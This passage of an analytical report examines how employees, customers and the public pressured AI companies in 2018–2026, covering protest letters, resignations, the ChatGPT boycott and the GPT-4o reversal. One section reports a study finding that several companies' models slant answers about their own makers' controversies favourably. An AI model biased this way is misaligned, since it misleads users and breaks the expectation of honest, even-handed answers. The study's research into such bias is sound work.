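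AI companies' warnings about their technology may be sincere, but they also publicize it by suggesting that it is very capable. Amodei repeated his warning about jobs just after Anthropic had announced a model that it considered too powerful to give to more than a few partners. Tangermann thinks the industry's "fearmongering" has alienated people. The warnings do not seem to have persuaded many people that the companies are honest. In May, only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and a third thought that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns.

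The effect of any one message is hard to measure. By the October survey, about a month after several AI leaders had called for slower development, opinion of AI had improved. The warnings or Trump's summit might have reassured people, or neither might have mattered.

Another common argument is that restricting American companies would be dangerous because the United States must not fall behind China. Pew Research Center found that most Americans think China is ahead in AI, but only 43% consider US leadership extremely or very important. In Morning Consult's survey, 22% agreed that AI companies strengthen the country as a technological and geopolitical leader. Because so few people want faster progress, this argument probably works better on officials than on the public.

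### When the product discusses its maker

Unlike carmakers, AI companies can also influence people through their products' answers, because people ask AI models for information, including about the companies that make them. Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether AI models play down their creators' controversies.

Finke and Casper chose seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of the stories came from the New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, between April 2024 and April 2026. They used an AI model to select those most likely to cause controversy or damage a company's reputation. They also added some stories suggested by policy and journalism experts, and others to fill gaps in the coverage of the Chinese companies. The final set had 206 negative stories.

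They then had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories using 25 prompt templates, and scored the answers for positive or negative spin. They wanted to know whether a company's models were more positive about its own controversies than about other companies'. They had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing the results.

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, and the evidence was strong (p < 0.00001 after correcting for testing several companies). There was no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The bias score is 0 for a model that shows no favouritism and 1 for a model that is entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others, whatever the story or prompt. xAI scored 0.15. Finke and Casper point out that no usable model could come near 1, so 0.15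 is more substantial than it sounds.

In one of the paper's most striking examples of the bias, Claude Opus 4.7 advised a user to keep their subscription when given a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. It called the delay "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". That answer is defensible, and a reader who saw it alone would have no reason to suspect bias, because the pattern appears only across many answers. Finke and Casper picked their examples because they were unusually favourable, and the prompts behind them pushed the model to take a single position.

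The study doesn't show that the companies intended this bias, which could be deliberate, an accidental result of training, or a goal that emerged in the models without anyone choosing it. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers changed anybody's opinion of a company. But the bias does conflict with some companies' published rules for their models. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users through "selective emphasis", and Anthropic says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help. This gap between rules and behaviour may be the good-faith kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. The bias could also weaken outside pressure on a company if people who ask its chatbot about a scandal involving the company get a slightly milder account.

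### Whether the companies mind being disliked

Axios argued in spring 2026 that the labs don't seem to care what the public thinks of them, since their leaders kept telling people to adopt AI or be left behind even as consumers grew more sceptical. The usage figures suggest why. If people keep signing up, a company loses little by being unpopular, and it may earn more by spending its time on a better model than on winning people over.

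Axios also suggested that the labs might regret this once they go public and have to show growing revenue every quarter. King's finding that companies' share prices fall when a boycott is announced offers some support. Bad publicity can lower a listed company's share price within a day, but OpenAI has no public share price.

The companies that listed long ago offer less support. Meta has been publicly traded for years, and Meta AI has the highest distrust of the four brands in the table. Google, also listed, has the best balance of trust and distrust, but it signed its Pentagon contract over its employees' objections. Shareholders who want revenue may push a company to respond to customers who are about to leave, but they have no obvious reason to worry about customers who disapprove and keep paying. Anthropic's listing is too recent to show whether it will matter.

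## Employee letters, resignations and refusals

Staff can put direct pressure on an AI company, because an engineer who stops work on a project can delay it. They are also closer to the decisions than customers or voters are, and sometimes learn of a contract while managers are still negotiating it. Since 2018 they have helped end a military contract at Google and a gagging clause at OpenAI. In 2026 they tried twice, unsuccessfully, to stop their employers from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

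### How a letter becomes a cost

Employees have more leverage when they are hard to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed protests by AI researchers and engineers between 2013 and 2019, and attributed their successes to a shared culture and a shortage of people who could do the work. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers who disliked a company's work should "vote with their feet", since "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

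An engineer who objects alone has little effect and may not know that anyone else objects, but a letter with a public count of signatures can show her that others do. Suppose 100 engineers dislike a contract. Ten will sign a letter whatever happens, another 20 once they see ten names, and another 40 once they see 30, so the letter ends with 70 signatures. If the group of 20 had needed to see 15 names first, the letter would have stalled at ten, even though just as many engineers disliked the contract. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people object.

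The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the February 2026 letter saw its purpose in much the same way. They accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that its rival would give in, and said this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

Signing a letter takes little effort, so executives can ignore it unless they think it will lead to something worse. In the model of concessions, a letter raises p, the chance that the company suffers harm, only if some of the signers might leave or stop work. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who tried to prevent Google's Pentagon contract, thought that who left mattered more than how many. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he writes that Google would not have cared about 100 ordinary research engineers quitting, because a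 few stars drive each team. He thought ten of the right people, or even one, might be enough.

Staff can also refuse a task without resigning. The company then has to find someone else to do it, or sack a person it needs for other work.

### Project Maven, 2018

Google's work on Maven became public in March 2018, and alarm spread within the company. An engineer named Liz Fong-Jones wrote about the project in an internal blog post, and a growing number of colleagues decided that it conflicted with Google's values, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. About 3,000 had signed a petition by April, and roughly 4,000 eventually did, asking Google to cancel the contract and declare that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Executives held a staff discussion with some of the employees who had written the petition, but it did not calm people down.

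A much smaller group of engineers had already refused an assignment to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed the air gap to win sensitive military contracts. After the engineers refused, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*, 2018). Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine. Current and former employees described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests, according to the Gulf Times reprint of the report.

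In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. This was a substantive concession, but less than the petitioners had asked for. Google let the contract run until it expired in March 2019 and did not promise to stay out of military work altogether.

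The cost of the concession is harder to estimate. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) puts Maven's value at $9 million, a tiny sum for Google. But many people saw Maven as a trial run for JEDI. Dropping Maven and the air gap put that much larger contract at risk, although Google might not have won it anyway.

The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* names Palantir as the successor, while other accounts name Amazon and Microsoft. The protest still slowed the military down, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes the rift as a setback for its efforts to develop AI. Google's restraint lasted about four and a half years, until it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract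 in December 2022. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

OpenAI gave way faster on a different issue, the agreements it had been asking departing employees to sign. These barred them for life from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

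Reporters published the terms that May. Within days Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from it. The company gave up only its power to silence people, and keeping that power would have put off potential recruits. The concession was also hard to take back, because a former employee with a written release can produce it in court.

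In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about the risks of their companies' work. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. Signers who were still bound by confidentiality may not have been able to give more.

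OpenAI had already granted most of the first request. It answered the rest by pointing to its anonymous hotline, which left the company in charge of how complaints were handled. The requests it did not take up would have let outsiders check its conduct. In the model of concessions, such checks are what make empty gestures harmful to the company.

### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

In late February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it dropped its limits on military use. Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter asking their leaders to keep refusing permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers, who did not work for any AI company, checked that each signer was a current employee and let people sign anonymously.

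| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 |
| 27 February | almost 400 | the remainder | more than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | about 800 | about 100 | nearly 900 |

The first count comes from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) and the second from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives the third. In the last row, the total comes from Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), and the split between the companies comes from The Next Web, which published it in April.

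The rapid growth fits the idea that people sign when they see others sign, though heavy news coverage could also explain it. About half of the first 450 signers gave their names. The final counts amount to about 0.4% of the workforce at Google's parent company and at least 1% at OpenAI, based on Axios' figures of nearly 200,000 and fewer than 10,000 employees. The number of OpenAI signers hardly changed after 28 February, while the number at Google rose by about 40%. OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, so its employees had less reason to sign a letter asking it to refuse.

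On the day OpenAI signed, Altman told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The deal came with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which critics thought were full of loopholes. OpenAI later agreed to renegotiate parts of the deal, but customers were also cancelling by then, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed. Google signed two months later, so the employees there who signed the letter gained nothing that lasted.

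On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief (a document in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic's challenge to the supply-chain label. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. They signed in a personal capacity and asked nothing of their employers, which made the brief safer to sign than a demand but put no direct pressure on Google or OpenAI.

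Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She gave up more by resigning than employees do by signing a letter, but OpenAI had already signed the deal, so the threat of her leaving could no longer change that decision.

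### The Google letter of spring 2026

In April, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for more than the February signers had. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, because it could not monitor how the military used its models in that work. More than 580 people had signed when the letter went out, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. A third of the signers asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. Google signed the contract the same day, and the number of signers later rose to about a thousand.

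The letter was probably too late to change the outcome. A Pentagon official had said in March that talks about classified use were under way. Turner and a few friends inside Google had started earlier, collecting about 250 signatures in a day or two in late February for a petition to Jeff Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing military use, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it on to senior policy staff. Turner never got an answer. Senior managers had meanwhile insisted that Google would not sign, which may have kept some people from protesting while a protest could still have made a difference.

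Resignations followed over the next six months, but the contract stayed in place. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, announced his departure in June in a letter saying management had "lost its moral compass", according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Turner left and published his account in July. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, stopped work after the contract became known by taking sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). That month the BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving DeepMind, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026).

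### Why staff lost leverage

Layoffs are the most common explanation for employees' weaker leverage, since a company that is cutting jobs may see resignations as a saving. This is plausible for ordinary engineers, and Belfield warned in 2020 that a growing supply of graduates could weaken their position. But it does not fit top researchers, a few of whom can evidently still hurt Google by leaving. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August 2026 several of them, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing labs while Google's next large model ran months late. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the day Google announced that Dean was leaving and Hassabis was moving to a chairman's role.

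Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to leave unless Google secured limits on military use, but he doesn't think Dean ever did. Dean left on good terms in August to start a company in which Google is investing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026). No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. So the defeat in April does not prove that a resignation threat from someone with enough leverage would have failed.

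It is also hard to tell from moves between labs whether employees left in protest. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gives reasons for DeepMind's troubles that are unrelated to weapons. Belfield cites more direct evidence from a small survey of British technology workers, in which 16% of those working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But the survey dates from 2019, and respondents may have remembered their motives as nobler than they were.

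Automation is a weaker explanation so far. The DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed thought shrinking headcounts had made internal pushback harder, and a former employee said companies hope AI may replace engineers. If they are right, ordinary engineers should lose leverage sooner than leading researchers. Layoffs would have the same effect, so the events of 2026 are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

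There is better evidence for the effect of closed forums. In 2018 a blog post on an internal network alerted thousands of people to Maven. By 2026 Google had closed many such channels, and *Management has lost its moral compass* (Business Today, 2026) quotes Mayrhofer as saying of the Pentagon deal that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company". Fear may also have played a part. *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020) reports that in December 2020 the US labour board accused Google of illegally spying on workers who were organising and of firing two of them.

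Staff could still find one another, though. Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, then wrote privately about the petition to those who had reacted with a heart. The February letter gathered hundreds of signatures from Google staff in two days on an outside website. The closures probably reduced the number of signatures, but another 3,000 probably would not have changed Google's answer.

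Management could also point to its rivals' deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But Google also had willing rivals in 2018, and it gave up Maven knowing that one of them could take the work. The rivals' recent agreements may have mattered more because they weakened employees' threat to leave. An engineer who wanted to move to a frontier lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms could really only go to Anthropic.

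The cost of conceding to a protest (C in the model) changed most. Maven was worth $9 million, whereas The Next Web valued the market for classified military AI at tens of billions of dollars. The treatment of Anthropic had also shown that a company that refused could lose business well beyond the contract. C therefore rose enormously between 2018 and 2026, while closed forums and a weaker job market probably lowered p. The rise in C alone would have been enough to defeat a protest as strong as the one in 2018.

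### Demands that companies grant

Boag and colleagues classified 150 protests by technology workers and found that 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. They quote a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." This implies that a letter should be enough only when the employer would lose little by agreeing to the demand, and most of the successes fit that pattern.

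In December 2016 more than 2,800 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. Twitter had been the only large technology company to oppose the idea publicly, but Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments. No such registry existed, so none of them had to give up a contract. In 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would not work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons. That November about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped to end compulsory arbitration for full-time staff, a change that affected only how Google handled its own disputes.

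A letter achieved less when its demand threatened sales. Five hundred Amazon employees asked the company in June 2018 to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon suspended the sales two years later, after millions of people had protested over the murder of George Floyd and IBM had left the business.

A company can lose a lot by accepting even a narrow demand. The February letter concerned only two uses of AI, and Turner's proposal would have let Google work with the military under conditions. Both were narrower than the Maven petition, but they failed because the Pentagon had made even those limits damaging to accept. Maven is the hardest success to explain only by what the company stood to lose, since Google also stepped back from JEDI. In that case, staff had not only signed a petition but also refused to build something Google needed in order to compete.

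These cases are not a fair sample, and nobody has published a reliable success rate for campaigns like these. The archive that Boag and colleagues used relies mostly on English-language news, which can miss failed campaigns that drew little attention, and they chose their main case studies because the campaigns had succeeded. They also note that Belfield discussed only a handful of protests and did not fully explain why some work.

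A failed protest may still change what staff do next. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) found that protests over social issues made organising over pay and working conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. Campaigning builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. Staff at DeepMind in Britain moved faster. By early May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there had voted to seek recognition, aiming to end military use of Google's AI (Fortune, 2026).

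Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediator. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 staff, and Google would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). That would be an enforceable duty, which none of the letters produced. But the request Google rejected in May was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson put it in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Recognition on those terms would make it easier for staff to organise but would not oblige Google to negotiate over who uses its models.

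## Customers: boycotts and switching

The Pentagon deal that divided OpenAI's staff also strengthened an existing customer boycott of ChatGPT. Customers can leave more easily than staff, since cancelling ChatGPT takes a few minutes and several rivals offer similar products. Within days of the deal, the campaign's organisers and the firms that track app use both published large figures, but the figures measured different things.

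### What QuitGPT counted

The organisers, who call themselves QuitGPT, accused OpenAI of accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. They urged people to switch to privacy-focused services such as Confer and Lumo, or to Gemini or Claude, but not to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. Soon after the deal, they claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, as Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. About a week after the deal, they claimed more than 2.5 million, according to Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even the larger figure was only about 0.3% of them.

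Both totals included people who had only shared a boycott message on social media and may not have had an account to cancel. In June the campaign gave a narrower count of 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Some of them may not have followed through, but the count allows a rough estimate of the most revenue OpenAI could have lost from them. Futurism reported in April that OpenAI expected its $20-a-month subscribers to fall by roughly 80%, to nine million, as it introduced a cheaper plan, which implies it had about 45 million. If all 700,000 had been $20 subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 1.6% of that group, or $14 million a month. Other people may have left without telling the campaign.

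The QuitGPT campaign already had other complaints about OpenAI before the Pentagon deal. Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign against several technology companies, recommended QuitGPT because of OpenAI's links to President Trump and to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Some people who cancelled may have cared more about that than about military AI.

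### How a 295% rise can be a small loss

The best-known measurement comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200% more than in the previous 30 days. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, when Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

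These are percentage changes in daily uninstalls, which are normally few, so even a large spike can have little effect on the total number of users. Suppose an app has 100 million users, and 100,000 of them (0.1%) delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise means that 395,000 people delete it, which is still only 0.4% of users. If deletions then run at three times their usual level for four days, 1.2 million people delete the app over those days, 800,000 more than usual, and the company loses an extra 0.8% of its users.

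Claude's smaller user base also made its percentage growth look more impressive. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, during the boycott, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If the same ratio held for daily users, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many people that day as Claude did.

ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the first Saturday and 5% on the Sunday. But Lee also found that they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline.

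Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and most ChatGPT users don't have one. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card payments that 2.4% of US consumers were paying for an OpenAI product in April 2026. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses some future revenue but no current subscription income.

### What happened in the following months

Uninstalls stayed high through March and then came down.

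| Period in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT uninstalls | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February (US) | +295% | The day before |
| 28 February to 3 March, daily average (US) | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| March | +413% | March 2025 |
| April | +132% | April 2025 |

The two yearly figures come from *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026), a report for The Verge. The article dates the 413% rise only to "last month", but Futurism's account of the same data confirms that the month was March.

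Yearly comparisons of uninstalls exaggerate the anger, because ChatGPT had far more users than a year before. Its monthly users were up 168% on the year in January and 78% in April. If the uninstall figures cover the same population, each user was about 1.3 times as likely to uninstall the app in April 2026 as in April 2025 (2.32 divided by 1.78). By the same method, the March rate was between two and three times that of a year earlier, which is still a real reaction but much smaller than the 413% increase suggests.

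By the middle of the year uninstalls had fallen back towards their average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, but its share of the AI assistant market had dropped below half for the first time, to 46.4% in May, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. A company can lose share while gaining users if the market grows fast enough, and people spent about twice as many hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

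ChatGPT had already been losing market share for at least a year, so the loss can't simply be attributed to the boycott. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported that its share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the Pentagon deal. Those numbers come from another tracking company, Apptopia, which measures share differently, so they can't be compared directly with Sensor Tower's figure for May.

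Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 65.8% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, while 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude. The 65.8% and the 3.7% are the same people, so Claude's audience must have been about one-eighteenth the size of ChatGPT's. Claude users who did not use ChatGPT therefore equaled about 2% of ChatGPT's audience, and some of them had probably never used ChatGPT. Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing" mobile users from ChatGPT. Most people who took up Claude seem to have added it to ChatGPT rather than switched.

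ChatGPT's daily mobile users in the United States fell by 12% between January and the June report. Switching to Claude can account for only a small part of that drop. Gemini's daily users rose by 13% over the same months, and some people used chatbots less.

### Protest or a better product

Customers often leave AI companies for ordinary reasons. Egan and colleagues had card records for 174 million American consumers and focused on the 82 million who used their cards regularly. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of paying customers were still subscribed a year later. At a constant monthly rate, that would mean losing between 6% and 13% of subscribers every month. The 700,000 pledges, made over more than three months, equaled 1.6% of OpenAI's $20 subscribers, so their effect would be hard to detect even if every pledge had led to a cancellation.

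Switching rose around major model releases. The researchers also estimated that people have much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general, and increasingly see the services as close substitutes. Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the records cannot show why any one customer left. Close substitutes make a boycott easy to join, because a person who objects to OpenAI gives up little by moving, but they also make it easy to come back when OpenAI releases a better model.

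Google could put Gemini into Android phones, Search and its office software, an advantage unrelated to the Pentagon. According to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), it also began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail and photos at the start of 2026. OpenAI's difficulties also predated the Pentagon deal. Futurism reported that the company had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, two months before the deal.

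The boycott probably helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT, but Claude was already growing. Anthropic said that daily sign-ups had tripled since November (Semafor, *Downloads of Anthropic's Claude surge after Pentagon spat*, 2026) and that paid subscribers had more than doubled since October (Carrier Management, 2026). Both periods began months before the deal. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* describes card data in which new subscriptions climbed fastest from late January through February, and credits product launches and viral marketing as well as the dispute. The sudden jump in downloads on the last weekend of February is much harder to explain without the dispute, because it coincided closely with the news.

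OpenAI said within days that it would amend the contract, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The company could not yet have known how many customers would stay away. If customers influenced the decision, they did so through bad publicity and the company's fear that things would get worse. That would fit King's finding that press coverage influences companies more than lost sales do.

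### How long a boycott's effect usually lasts

*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) is one of the few studies to match a political boycott with records of what people bought. It covers Goya, a large American brand of Latin food. In July 2020 Goya's chief executive praised Donald Trump, and critics called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying Goya products to show their approval.

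The boycott got far more attention on social media and in the news, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, an increase that disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties sales rose by 56.4%, mostly because of first-time buyers who did not keep buying. In heavily Democratic counties sales fell modestly for up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Latino customers, who are Goya's core market and tend to vote Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases. In Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, Anna Tuchman said that without sales data, anyone following the reaction would have thought it "probably catastrophic for the brand".

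ChatGPT's uninstalls followed a broadly similar course, rising sharply and then fading over weeks or months. The comparison is limited, because supporters can buy extra beans for a week, but a cancelled subscription stays cancelled until the customer decides to return. The backlash also benefited a competitor, Anthropic. People who approved of its refusal downloaded Claude, and many liked it enough to keep using it, whereas Goya's new customers had bought beans to make a point. Apptopia's June report put Claude's daily mobile users in the United States at about 12 times the number at the start of the year.

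### The revolt over GPT-4o

Another group of ChatGPT users had already got OpenAI to reverse a decision by complaining instead of leaving. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model OpenAI removed, often as a friend or a source of comfort, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced"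 or "imposed", the share was just over half. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. The way OpenAI removed the model may therefore have turned private disappointment into a public demand, though 31 posts are too few to settle it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used OpenAI's own GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or kept. About one in five asked for more control over which model they used. Only 1% wanted compensation or a similar remedy. Wu checked only part of the classification against a human reader's, so small differences between categories are unreliable.

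Neither study can show how many customers cancelled or cared. But the posts suggest why so many people stayed to argue. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu's model could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. People who felt attached to this particular model could not take it to a competitor, so protest was the only way they might get it back. QuitGPT's supporters, by contrast, could find a similar service elsewhere but had little chance of negotiating over a military contract.

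The success lasted six months. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Wu found more posts around this second removal than at any other time in the study, but OpenAI went ahead. The roughly two weeks' notice addressed part of the complaint about the first removal, and users had had six months to get used to newer models. OpenAI also had a reason to want GPT-4o gone, since it had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements.

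The restoration was a real concession, because users got back what OpenAI had taken away. But it required little of OpenAI, which only had to keep running a model it already owned, and no government or business partner stood to lose by it. Cancelling the Pentagon contract would have meant giving up a powerful customer and perhaps inviting the treatment Anthropic had received. That difference in what OpenAI stood to lose probably explains the two outcomes better than the size of the protests does, since QuitGPT claimed far more supporters than #Keep4o had accounts.

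### Whether business buyers reacted

A business customer that leaves could do more damage than an individual subscriber, because one company may pay for thousands of staff. Individuals supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite. At Anthropic they supplied only about 20%. OpenAI is therefore more exposed to a consumer boycott than Anthropic, but its exposure falls as its other business grows.

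There is hardly any public evidence on whether businesses left OpenAI over the Pentagon deal. The card studies exclude business accounts, and counts of deleted phone apps do not include companies that move their software to another supplier's model. QuitGPT aimed at individual subscribers. Corporate customers have joined other boycotts, as advertisers did against Facebook in 2020, but pausing an advertisement is easier than replacing a model that staff and software depend on. A business that changes supplier may have to repeat security checks and retrain employees.

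Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that a growing share of firms use several models, but most concentrate their use on one. A firm that has already tried Claude could switch to it faster than one that has not, so customers' threat to leave a supplier is becoming more credible. The research predates the boycott and does not cover how firms respond to a supplier's politics.

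The clearest pressure on business buyers in early 2026 came from the government and pushed them away from Anthropic. The supply-chain risk designation gave companies that sell to the military a reason to drop Claude, whatever they thought of the dispute. According to Apptopia, Claude still held a much larger share of the business market than of the consumer market. Some firms may have chosen Claude because they admired Anthropic's refusal, but their purchases would look the same in the sales figures as those of firms that preferred it for writing code.

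## The Pentagon contracts of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Over the next four months Anthropic refused this term, while OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted versions of it. The four companies faced nearly the same demand under very different amounts of public pressure, so comparing their contracts helps show what the pressure could change.

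### From negotiation to ban

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. When the Pentagon asked it to remove every restriction, Anthropic kept only its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

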